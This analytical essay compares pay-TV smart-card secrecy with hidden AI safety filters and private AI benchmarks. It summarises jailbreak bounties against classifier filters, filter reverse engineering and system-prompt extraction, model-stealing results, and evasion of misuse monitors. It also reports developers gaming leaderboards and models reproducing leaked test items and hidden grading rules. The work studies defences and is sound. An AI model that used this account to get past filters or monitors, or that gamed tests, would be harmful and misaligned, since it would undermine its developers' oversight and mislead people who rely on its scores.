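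That comparison assumes that a test by an employee is worth as much as a test by an outsider. Anderson thought that evaluators paid by a vendor were often much worse at finding flaws than rivals or ambitious students, so fewer outsiders might be enough. His theorem also requires many independent bugs, which testers find at random and developers fix at once. Smart cards fit these conditions poorly, because a single flaw that exposed a global secret could ruin a whole generation of cards.

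Anderson's theorem that open and closed systems are equally safe applies under ideal conditions, and he didn't claim that it holds in practice. He compared it to a theorem in economics that all well-designed auctions raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Real auctions raise very different amounts, and economists use the theorem to identify which conditions to examine. For a hidden design, one of the most important conditions is how many friendly and hostile people choose to study it.

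### Park and Park's game

In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (October 2026), Park and Park centre their model on that choice. They describe the paper as the first game-theoretic analysis of the question. Sunoo Park had also worked on the paper by Hall and colleagues.

The simplest version of the model has two systems, one open and one closed, and two examiners who look for flaws in them. Each examiner is either good and reports a flaw so that the owner can fix it, or bad and exploits or sells it. Studying the closed system costs k more than studying the open one, which is free. Each examiner picks one system, or neither, without knowing the other's choice. The first to find a flaw earns a reward of V_G if good or V_B if bad. Park and Park assume that V_B is larger, because a report usually earns far less than a sale to criminals.

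If several examiners choose the same system, examiner i finds the flaw first with probability

p_i = w(s_i) / Σ w(s_j)

Here s_i is examiner i's skill, and w is an increasing function that turns skill into a weight. The sum covers everyone examining that system. An examiner with no competition is certain to win. If two examiners have weights of 2 and 1, the first wins two times out of three.

The open system is free, so an examiner will pay k only for a better chance of winning. Suppose an examiner would win with probability p_C on the closed system and p_O on the open one. The closed system is the better choice if

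V × (p_C − p_O) > k

If k = 1, V_B = 4 and V_G = 1.5, a bad examiner chooses the closed system when it raises the chance of winning by more than 1/4, while a good examiner needs an increase of more than 2/3. If the increase is between 1/4 and 2/3, the bad examiner chooses the closed system and the good one stays with the open system.

Lemma 1 extends this result to any equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither examiner would gain by choosing differently. If V_B ≥ 2k, the person who finds the closed system's flaw is more likely to be bad than the person who finds the open system's flaw. This condition, which the example meets (4 > 2), ensures that the closed system is worth attacking. If k were much higher, both examiners might choose the open system, and secrecy would then fully protect the closed one.

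The lemma compares the finders, given that someone finds a flaw. An owner also wants to know how likely anyone is to find one. Simple calculations with the same rewards show why this matters. Suppose each examiner has a 20% chance of being bad, and the examiners are almost equally skilled, so each wins about half the time when they choose the same system.

In equilibrium, bad examiners choose the closed system and good ones choose the open system. A bad examiner on the closed system has an 80% chance of being alone there and otherwise wins half the time, so its overall chance of winning is 90%. On the open system, its chance would be 60%. The 30-percentage-point difference is enough to attract a bad examiner but not a good one. There is a 36% chance that at least one of the two examiners is bad, in which case a bad examiner finds the closed system's flaw.

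The owner of the closed system could open its design to examination too. If the examiners then chose between the two systems at random, at least one would examine the owner's system 75% of the time. A bad examiner would be first 15% of the time, less than half as often as when the design is hidden.

The result reverses if each examiner has an 80% chance of being bad. The two examiners cannot both profit from choosing the closed system, because it would become too crowded. If they follow the same strategy, each examines the closed system only a quarter of the time.

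| Chance that an examiner is bad | Bad examiner first on the closed system | Bad examiner first on the open system | Bad examiner first on the closed system if its owner opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 0% | 15% |
| 80% | 44% | 69% | 60% |

Lemma 1 still holds in the second row. Everyone who finds the closed system's flaw is hostile, compared with about 73% of those who find the open system's. But more than half the time nobody examines the closed system, so its owner is safer keeping the design hidden. Obscurity can therefore work when there are few examiners and most of them are hostile.

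### Many examiners

That advantage disappears as the number of examiners grows. In their larger model, Park and Park let this number vary randomly around an average. The two systems can differ in value, and each examiner has a private level of motivation, z, which multiplies the value of winning. A good examiner may now be more motivated than a particular bad one, and Park and Park assume only that bad examiners tend to be more motivated. This means that for any positive value of z, a larger share of bad examiners than of good ones exceeds it.

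Theorem 1 has three parts, which hold in every equilibrium:

- (a) Given that someone finds a flaw, a good examiner is more likely to be first on the open system than on the closed one.
- (b) If the average number of examiners is large enough, this remains true when the comparison includes cases in which nobody finds a flaw.
- (c) A bad examiner is more likely to be first on the closed system than on the open one, again counting every case. This requires a large enough average number of examiners and relatively few good examiners with very high motivation.

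Formally, the last condition concerns h_G(z) and h_B(z), the densities of good and bad examiners at motivation z. The ratio h_G(z)/h_B(z) must stay at or below some number smaller than 1 once z is high enough. Park and Park think this is realistic because the largest financial rewards go to people who exploit flaws.

Parts (b) and (c) require many examiners because a closed system's best protection is the chance that nobody will examine it. If an average of five people examine a system, that chance is less than 1%. Secrecy then has little effect on whether someone finds the flaw, but it still affects who is likely to find it. A second theorem extends the comparison to any finite number of open and closed systems with different values and costs.

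Park and Park also estimated how many examiners would be enough, assuming that the two systems were equally valuable and that 20% of examiners were bad. When good examiners were on average half as motivated as bad ones, between 6 and 28 were enough, depending on the cost of the closed system and how much skill mattered. When the two groups were almost equally motivated, the range was 15 to 4,303. These are cautious upper limits, so the true numbers are probably lower. But a small company cannot assume that even 28 capable people are interested in its product.

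### Where the assumptions matter

Theorem 1 requires that some good examiners, however few, can study the open system without effort. People who discover a flaw by accident meet this condition, and Park and Park say that such discoveries are fairly common. But if every examiner must spend even a little effort, competition drives away all but the most motivated as the number of examiners grows. This happens on both open and closed systems, and the mix of good and bad examiners becomes similar in both. Park and Park expect open systems to remain safer for realistic numbers of examiners, but they have not proved it.

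Examining a system takes effort and can carry legal risk. Park and Park consider both, so their open system is one whose owner welcomes scrutiny, for example by promising not to sue honest researchers. A company that publishes its design but threatens the people who study it has only partly opened the system.

The model also ends at the point where someone finds a flaw. Park and Park count a flaw found by a good examiner as a gain for security because they assume it will be fixed. They acknowledge that AI tools now find flaws faster than developers can fix them. They argue that this may strengthen their conclusion, since good examiners have less reason to report flaws that nobody fixes, while AI makes flaws easier for bad examiners to exploit.

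This is a reasonable prediction about who will study closed systems. But the model omits that slow repairs also reduce the value of a good examiner's discovery on an open system. If a researcher publishes a flaw in a chip inside millions of receivers, and replacing the chips will take ten years, attackers may benefit more than users. That would put the flaw close to the military case in Swire's table. It may be better to publish the design, so that good examiners can find such flaws early, but delay publishing the details of a flaw that nobody can yet fix.

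The closed system must also be worth attacking. For a minor product, V_B may be so low that nobody bothers to study it, and obscurity may protect it for years. But a product can become more valuable while its design stays the same, and its owner may then discover too late that it had been safe because nobody was interested in it.

### What the models imply for pay television

Successful pay-TV companies were worth attacking because pirate cards could earn their makers and dealers a lot of money. A researcher who reported a flaw could hope for a publication or perhaps some consulting work. V_B was therefore far higher than V_G in the model.

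Some people tried to break pay-television encryption because they wanted to watch programmes they couldn't buy legally. When Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany had no legal way to watch it, and Anderson reports that they put considerable energy into breaking the system. Selling them a subscription would have removed their motive, and people with their skills might otherwise have reported flaws.

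American anti-circumvention law made studying a card riskier for good examiners by exposing them to lawsuits. Pirates who were already breaking the law, or who worked in Canada, had less reason to care. Park and Park's model assumes the same examination cost, k, for good and bad examiners. If k is higher for good examiners, even fewer of them will study a closed system. Anderson observed that a legal ban on reporting defects can have much the same effect as tamper-resistant hardware.

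The history of DVB fits this pattern fairly well. Academic cryptographers studied the Common Scrambling Algorithm after it leaked, and some proposed repairs. Vendors' card designs stayed closed, and most of the outsiders known to have studied them were pirates or engineers working for competitors. But this does not prove that openness caused the difference. A cipher is a natural subject for a mathematician, and pirates had little reason to break this one because card sharing was easier.

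Under these models, secrecy probably gave a large operator limited protection. Its card attracted enough hostile examiners that someone was likely to open it, and hiding the design kept away people who might have reported its flaws first. An operator with few viewers was closer to the second row of the table, where most potential examiners are hostile and often none of them looks. It had more reason to keep its design secret, unless it shared the design with a larger operator whose card was worth opening.

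Vendors could also make an attack less profitable by shortening the time pirates had to recover their costs. Suppose that opening a card costs $500,000 and that selling copies brings in $50,000 a month. Pirates would earn $2.4 million from a card that stays in use for four years, but only $300,000 from one that lasts six months, which is less than they would spend. A replacement card usually costs less to open than the first, however, because the pirates have kept their laboratory and gained experience. A vendor that relies on a hidden design therefore has to change it substantially with each new card, so that pirates cannot reuse much of what they learned from the last one.

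## Can a hidden AI safety filter be reconstructed from outside?

Outsiders can reconstruct most of a hidden safety filter if they have a copy of it on their own computer. A filter on the developer's server is harder to study, because outsiders can only send it messages and see what it blocks. Researchers have still imitated such filters, and attackers have sometimes got past them, but no published work seems to have recovered one exactly.

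### A smart card and a safety filter

The comparison with pay television depends mainly on where the filter runs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the download usually includes the model's filter, if it has one.

| | Pay-TV smart card | Filter shipped with an open-weight model or on a phone | Filter on a developer's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the device? | The subscriber or the pirate | The user | The developer |
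| Can the owner log and limit attempts? | No | No | Yes, for each account |
| Does one secret serve every copy? | The algorithms and card software do | Yes | There is one filter, but all users face it |
| How fast can the owner replace it? | Keys within minutes, cards within months | Phones can update quickly, but downloaded models stay as they are | Days or weeks, with nothing for users to install |
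| What does an attacker gain? | Free television until the next change | Forbidden output, or a model with no filter | Forbidden answers, which the developer cannot take back |

Pirates could study a card undetected, but someone studying a filter on a server has to use an account. The developer can record the account's messages, limit their number or close the account. By Swire's reasoning, a developer who can limit attempts has a better case for secrecy than a pay-TV vendor had. But a determined attacker can get around per-account limits by opening more accounts.

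A filter on the user's own device is less protected than a smart card, because it is ordinary software without the physical defences of the card's chip.

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Even on a server, the filter resembles a global secret in that a jailbreak that works for its discoverer will generally work for anyone else who learns it, until the developer changes the filter.

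Pay-television pirates and people trying to get past an AI filter also want different things. A pirate's customers need a new control word every few seconds, so an operator can cut them off by replacing its cards. Somebody who has obtained instructions for making a weapon can keep them even if the developer improves the filter the next day. Updating a filter therefore protects an AI developer mainly against later attackers.

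### Filters on users' own devices

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released to the public in August 2022, came with a filter meant to block explicit pictures. The filter compared each new picture with 17 "sensitive concepts" and blacked out any that was too similar to one of them. Its code was public, but the developers supplied the concepts only as long lists of numbers, so nobody could read what they were.

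*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) recovered 15 of the filter's 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. The concepts were ordinary words and phrases, so the list was about as easy to guess as a weak password. After publishing, the researchers learned that a little-known public repository already contained a list of the concepts, and that list confirmed their results.

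All 17 concepts concerned sex and nudity. The filter did not check for violence or gore, and companies that built products on Stable Diffusion had no documentation of this gap. The researchers also found that the filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman.

The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. They said they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content, a motive unrelated to stopping attackers. Rando and colleagues considered this a valid point but thought the disadvantages of secrecy outweighed it. Their results support this view, since they could produce pictures that the filter was meant to block without knowing any of the hidden concepts. The secrecy mostly inconvenienced people who wanted to know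 what the filter covered so they could add to it.

Apple's NeuralHash received more public scrutiny. In 2021 Apple announced that its devices would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. NeuralHash turned each photograph into a short fingerprint, which the system compared with a database of fingerprints of known illegal images. *SoK* (2022), a survey of ways to moderate encrypted services, explains that users could not view the database. But NeuralHash had to run on their devices.

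That program did not stay private for long. Works listed in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) show that in 2021 outsiders converted it to a standard format and published collisions, which are pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. A collision could make an innocent photograph match an illegal one. Some collisions occurred naturally in ImageNet, a large public collection of pictures. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) examined the system's weaknesses and concluded that the general approach had drawbacks for large-scale use.

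Apple paused the rollout. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) attributes the pause to strong criticism from various groups, much of it about surveillance, so the reverse engineering was at most part of the reason. The hidden database itself caused distrust because users could not check what was in it. The same paper tested one version of this fear and found that altering 5% of the database in a scanner of this kind allowed it to be used for physical surveillance with a success rate above 40%.

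NeuralHash therefore had two secrets, the program and the database. The program was on users' devices and became public within months. The database was better protected, but Apple had to ask people to trust a list they could not see.

### What a server gives away

When a model runs on a server, outsiders see only its answers, but these can reveal more than the developer intended. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of several commercial models through OpenAI's paid interfaces for programmers. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every word or part of a word that could come next.

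For two of OpenAI's smaller models, Ada and Babbage, the whole layer cost less than $20 to recover. This also revealed each model's width, the number of values in its internal state (1,024 and 2,048). For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the width, for less than $200, and estimated that the full layer would cost under $2,000. Developers had kept such details out of their technical reports, citing competition and safety.

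The researchers obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers, warned every service they knew to be vulnerable, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive, and unlike EchoStar, they had no hardware to replace.

The last layer is a relatively small part of a model, and nobody could run a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo from it alone. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that earlier methods for copying whole neural networks exactly do not scale to models of this size. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists only isolated components that researchers had extracted from large language models by November of that year: the procedure for choosing the next word, prompts, and the last layer.

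None of those components is a safety filter, but *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports training imitations of the hidden filters of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 from those systems' responses. An imitation can agree with the original on most messages and still differ on the unusual ones, which are the ones that matter to an attacker. Even so, a good imitation would take away some of the server's advantage, because an attacker could study it in private.

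### System prompts

The system prompt is the easiest of these secrets to extract, because a user who gets the model to repeat it obtains the developer's own wording. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to output its instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney. Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were genuine.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024. In the description of its cybersecurity filters, Anthropic says that techniques for making Claude reveal its system prompt are not a cybersecurity risk and that it does not intend to prevent them.

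xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing in May 2025 because of a scandal. Someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without authorisation, and Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI promised to put its prompts online so that the public could review changes to them. Publication does not prove that the published text is the one in use, but users who get the chatbot to repeat its instructions can compare the two.

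A developer loses very little by publishing its system prompt if its safeguards do not depend on the prompt being secret. This is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to a text that was likely to leak anyway. Developers may keep their prompts private for commercial reasons, because a well-written prompt is useful to a competitor.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed figures on attempts to break the filters on its servers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that guard Claude. One reads the user's message, and the other checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics that an AI model uses to generate their training examples.

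The paper disclosed much of the design, including the training method and the constitution of a version aimed at chemical weapons, but left out "certain details to preserve system security". Anthropic also described the architecture to the people it paid to attack the system. They could send messages to the trained classifiers but had no copy to examine. The test was close to the one Kerckhoffs would have wanted, because the attackers knew the general design.

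Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active over two months. Its best estimate of their combined effort was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, though it usually quotes the cautious figure of more than 3,000. The testers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would make Claude answer all ten dangerous questions. None of their 113 reports contained one, even when Anthropic accepted answers with half the detail of an unfiltered model's. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the questions, across several reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 for partial successes.

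This version of the filter was too strict to sell because it would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A later version refused only 0.38% more than an unfiltered model. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, while Claude alone blocked 14%. The paid testers had not attacked this later version.

Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week in February 2025 trying to get a filtered Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants got past the first question and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and they shared $55,000. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and another used a technique that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

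The software developer Simon Willison had criticised the first test for counting only universal jailbreaks. He thought a technique that worked on some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Anthropic set the strict standard because it reasoned that a person without expertise would need reliable answers at nearly every step of a long process. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simplified model based on their best tester, who got a detailed answer 60% of the time. If a process has ten independent steps and the attacker needs full detail on every one, the chance of success is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

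Pay-TV pirates faced a similar problem in 2011, when an attack on the Common Scrambling Algorithm recovered too few control words for continuous viewing. But a viewer needs every control word from the same broadcast, while somebody planning a weapon can look up some steps elsewhere. Willison's objection is strongest for an expert who is missing only one answer.

### The second generation

Further testing exposed weaknesses in the first filter, which judged questions and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built three successors. The first of these checked each answer together with its question. Paid testers attacked all four systems. The researchers counted a technique as a serious flaw if it got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unfiltered model's answers.

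| Filter | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Question and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The final version's only serious flaw took its discoverer 30 hours, and the testers spent about 1,736 hours on that version in total.

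The improvement is probably real, but the last row is based on a single flaw. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 flaws. If flaws turned up at random, there would still have been about a 12% chance of seeing one or none, so luck could explain the difference between the first and last rows. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

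The drop in computing is clearer. The first generation added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds roughly 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. The saving comes from a first check that uses very little computing. It reads signals inside Claude while Claude writes, and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier that uses more. In a month of real traffic, the first check passed on about 5.5%.

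Cunningham and colleagues published this architecture in some detail, including the formula that combines the two scores. But outsiders cannot see the internal signals that the first check uses, because the model's weights are on Anthropic's servers. If the weights leaked, an attacker could study those signals at leisure. The filter therefore depends partly on the secrecy of the weights, which are much harder to replace.

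### Knowing the rules and getting past them

Reconstructing a filter can mean learning what it blocks or finding a way past it, and an attacker can do either without the other. The winners of Anthropic's public challenge got past a filter they could not inspect. Card-sharing pirates likewise did not need to understand the cipher.

An attacker can also know a filter's rules and still fail to get past it. Anthropic has published a detailed list of what the cybersecurity filter on its Claude Fable 5 model should and should not block. The list divides requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. Anthropic admits that the filter also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. An attacker who reads the list learns what the filter is for, but not which unusual wording it would miss. Security professionals can use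 the list to tell whether a refusal was intentional, and complain if it was a mistake.

A filter's trained classifier is more useful to attackers than its rules, because anyone with a copy could test attacks on it without being noticed. The exact instructions given to a monitoring system are also more useful to them than the rules. A developer can publish the rules and keep the classifier and instructions private.

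Getting past the filter doesn't guarantee a useful answer either, because a jailbreak can make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with a test of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but its score fell to 32% under one jailbreak technique and 49% under another. The researchers found the difference between the two techniques worrying because it suggested that attackers could develop others that reduce the model's capability less.

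A filter can fail without being attacked, and keeping its design secret does not help when that happens. In the first bounty programme, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that a programming error had let text through after the filter had flagged it. A much larger lapse became public in August 2026, when *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had left these filters off for 11 months in conversations with contractors.

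Developers also exempt some people deliberately. Anthropic's safeguards plan lets certain users work with models whose output these classifiers do not restrict. Anyone who stole such an account would be like a pirate with a genuine smart card, and would not need to know anything about the filter.

### Do monitoring and quick updates change the odds?

Anthropic argued that the test jailbroken in February 2025 had been easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic had also left the filter unchanged all week so that participants could look for flaws in a fixed version. Anthropic wrote that in normal service it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the filter, investigate them and update the classifiers.

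Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon nevertheless got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The American government responded on 12 June with export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough to comply, so it suspended both models for everyone.

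*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) notes that the new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

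Nineteen days is short compared with the months a card change took in pay television, and the model's users had nothing to install. That time included negotiations and government testing, so the technical repair may have been faster. But the service was unavailable throughout, so the episode does not show how well a developer can repair a filter while attackers are still using the model. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak was minor, and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. A technique that exploited something more fundamental might take much longer to block.

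Monitoring can catch misuse that the filter misses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones. The paper reports that since June 2026 the system has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. It explains the technique but gives the wording of Claude's instruction only as an illustration. This is sensible, because knowing that Anthropic monitors conversations may deter people from misuse, but knowing the exact instruction may help them evade detection.

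The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so a conversation that both miss does not count against the system. The false-positive rate was 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. That is far too many for people to read closely, so the system also ranks conversations by priority.

Unlike DirecTV, an AI developer can look for misuse in its own records. It can also look outside them. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic invited people to report universal jailbreaks they had found on social media and public forums that related to biological threats.

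Anthropic can update its safeguards quickly only if someone reads the reports of jailbreaks. *Anthropic* (2026), an article published on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr on 5 December 2026, relayed a researcher's complaint that one of his jailbreaks still worked and that the company was not answering his emails. In July, he and colleagues from the security group SEI CERT had described several ways around the company's safeguards. This is one person's account, and the jailbreak may be minor, but a delay of months would weaken Anthropic's argument considerably.

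On balance, monitoring and updates give a developer an advantage over a pay-TV operator, especially against attacks that take many attempts or conversations. They help less against a person who needs only one answer and gets it before anyone notices. Anthropic has written that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

### AI agents and the cost of reverse engineering

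Opening a smart card took rare skills and patience. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now supply some of both. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. A filter on a phone is software, so such models should make it easier to reverse-engineer.

Developers cannot easily stop their models from helping with reverse engineering, because defenders need the same skills. Security staff reverse engineer malware every day to find out what it does, and Anthropic's published list for Fable 5 includes this work among the harmless uses that the filter is not meant to block.

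The evidence about filters on servers is more limited. In the first bounty programme, some testers used other language models to develop their attacks, and none found a universal jailbreak. A year later, automation seems to have made more difference. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version of the new filter, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one with "substantial effort and automated tools". The footnote gives no hours or costs, so readers cannot tell how much of the success was due to the tools and how much to the experts.

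Defenders automate as well. Sharma and colleagues had a language model invent new attacks and trained their classifiers on the results.

Agents probably weaken a filter on a user's device more than one on a server. On the device, an agent can study the software for as long as its owner pays for the computing, without the developer seeing. On the server, it still has to send its attempts to the developer. People who had permission to attack the final version of Anthropic's filter found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts. An agent without permission might make that many attempts quickly and cheaply, but it would set off the filter so often that the developer should notice long before it finished.

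## Can the tests used to judge an AI model stay secret?

Testers can keep an AI test's questions secret for a while if they show them to few people and replace them regularly. But even when the questions are secret, a model can still notice that it is being tested, and recent models often do.

### Why a test differs from a lock

A well-designed lock still works after a burglar has read its plans, but a test may stop working once its questions become known. A developer can then prepare a model for those questions without improving the ability they were written to measure. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people adopt it as a target.

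Hall and colleagues apply the law to the metrics developers use throughout an AI system, from the first stage of training to the safeguards they add at the end. Disclosing a metric makes it easier to game, which is a reason to keep it private. But the metric is also part of how the system works, so anyone who studies the system without it, for instance to look for bias, will get an incomplete picture. Hall and colleagues therefore see important benefits in disclosure. They know of no good analogue in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because its details are public.

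Testers can keep individual questions secret while publishing the method and the property being measured. Cryptographers make a similar separation between a secret key, which becomes useless once published, and the design that uses it. Like keys, test questions can be hidden and replaced. DirecTV's Black Sunday program would also have been worthless if the company had published it first, but keys are a closer analogy because Black Sunday was a single trick, and testers want to measure many models over several years.

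The comparison with pay TV has limits. A pay-TV operator never had to show a pirate its keys, but a tester has to show the model the questions, and a commercial model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can see them. One random key also protects a channel as well as another, whereas new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so scores from different years may not be comparable. Pay-TV operators could see counterfeit cards on sale, but the only sign of a leaked test is higher scores, which the developer was hoping for.

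Publishing the method also carries some risk, because a developer who knows the format can write thousands of similar questions and train a model on them. This does no harm if the model learns the underlying skill, but it may learn only the format.

### How answers reach the model

Contamination means that a model has obtained information about a test's answers other than by using the ability being tested. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five kinds by what it takes to prevent each.

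| Kind | What reaches the model | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The questions, in any form | Keeping them out of the training data |
| Derivative | The published material behind the questions | Checking sources, or combining several in one question |
| Temporal | The outcome of an event that the model is supposed to predict | Asking about events still undecided when training ended |
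| Distributional | The pattern that the questions follow | Changing names and numbers, or generating new versions |
| Acquired | Answers that the model finds during the test | Isolating the model and reading the record of what it did |

Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination, in which the test questions appear in the model's training data. If a confidential medical test is based on published case reports, for example, a model trained on those reports can still recall the answers.

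Direct contamination has become easier to prove. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined base models, which have been through only the first, general stage of training, from the Chinese companies Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. Baidu's model reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, including a misspelling. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K.

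These estimates are probably too low, because a question counted only if the model reproduced all of it along with the answer. A model may also have learned answers that it doesn't reproduce.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, marking every reproduced question as wrong. Baidu's model lost 16.6 points and fell from first of the four to last, while DeepSeek's lost 1.5. This shows how much of a score could have come from memory, but not what the model can do, since it may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. On HumanEval, for example, the adjustment cut the score of Baidu's model from 100% to under 4%, which is unlikely to reflect its programming ability.

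Scoring rules can leak as well. Terminal-Bench is a set of computer tasks scored by automatic checks that the model is not supposed to see. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker and found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote out apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. In a separate exercise, the researchers asked the model to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach. It listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden check used, though the instructions did not mention any. This is weak evidence by itself, because a music student could guess the usual ranges. Schaeffer and Räuker's own result is harder to explain without a leak, because the model kept applying a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it.

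### Private test sets

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to measure how well a system learns something new. It publishes its testing software, the models' results and some of the puzzles, but hides the puzzles that count towards official scores. This is similar to publishing a system's design but keeping its key secret.

ARC Prize has two hidden sets of puzzles because it cannot control all the computers involved. A private set, available to a few trusted parties, decides the ranking in its competition. A semi-private set is for testing commercial models, which requires sending the puzzles to the developers' servers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the semi-private set for ARC-AGI-2, the version released in early 2025, had 120 puzzles, and acknowledges some risk of leakage.

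ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain its puzzles, but it expects the puzzles to become less secret over time and releases a new version of the test about once a year. DVB also relied on confidentiality agreements to protect the Common Scrambling Algorithm, but it had no cheap replacement when the secret came out. The year between ARC Prize's versions is still much longer than the few seconds that a DVB control word lasts.

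Developers can also learn about a hidden test from the scores alone. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Meta and Google have been able to game the rankings on "chatbot arenas", websites that rank models by users' votes, by testing several versions of their models there.

A developer can exaggerate a model's ability on a hidden test without anyone seeing the questions, by submitting several versions and announcing only the best score. Suppose the test has 500 questions and the developer submits ten versions, each with a true success rate of 80%, and their mistakes are independent. The standard error of each score, meaning the typical size of its random variation, is about 1.8 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will score about 2.8 points above the true rate.

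Swire's point about repeated attacks applies to hidden tests, because each use reveals a little more about the test. ARC Prize tells developers not to use its evaluations as a development tool and limits how many models it tests, partly to reduce exposure of the puzzles.

### Checking for a leak

The simplest check is to compare a model's score on public questions with its score on new ones. Suppose it gets 80% on 500 public questions and 70% on 500 fresh ones of equal difficulty. The standard error of the gap is

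√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. The 10-point gap is therefore about 3.7 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 4,000 comparisons.

The result also gives a rough idea of how many questions leaked. The model would have answered 70% of the leaked questions correctly anyway, so memorising one raises its chance of success by only 30 points. A 10-point gap therefore implies that it had memorised about a third of the public questions. Marking that third as wrong, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did, would reduce the public score to about 47%, far below the 70% the model can score without memorising.

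Small tests make the check much weaker, even when the gap stays the same:

| Questions in each set | Standard error of the gap | Size of a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.6 points | 1.2 standard errors |
| 120 | 5.6 points | 1.8 standard errors |
| 500 | 2.7 points | 3.7 standard errors |
| 2,000 | 1.4 points | 7.4 standard errors |

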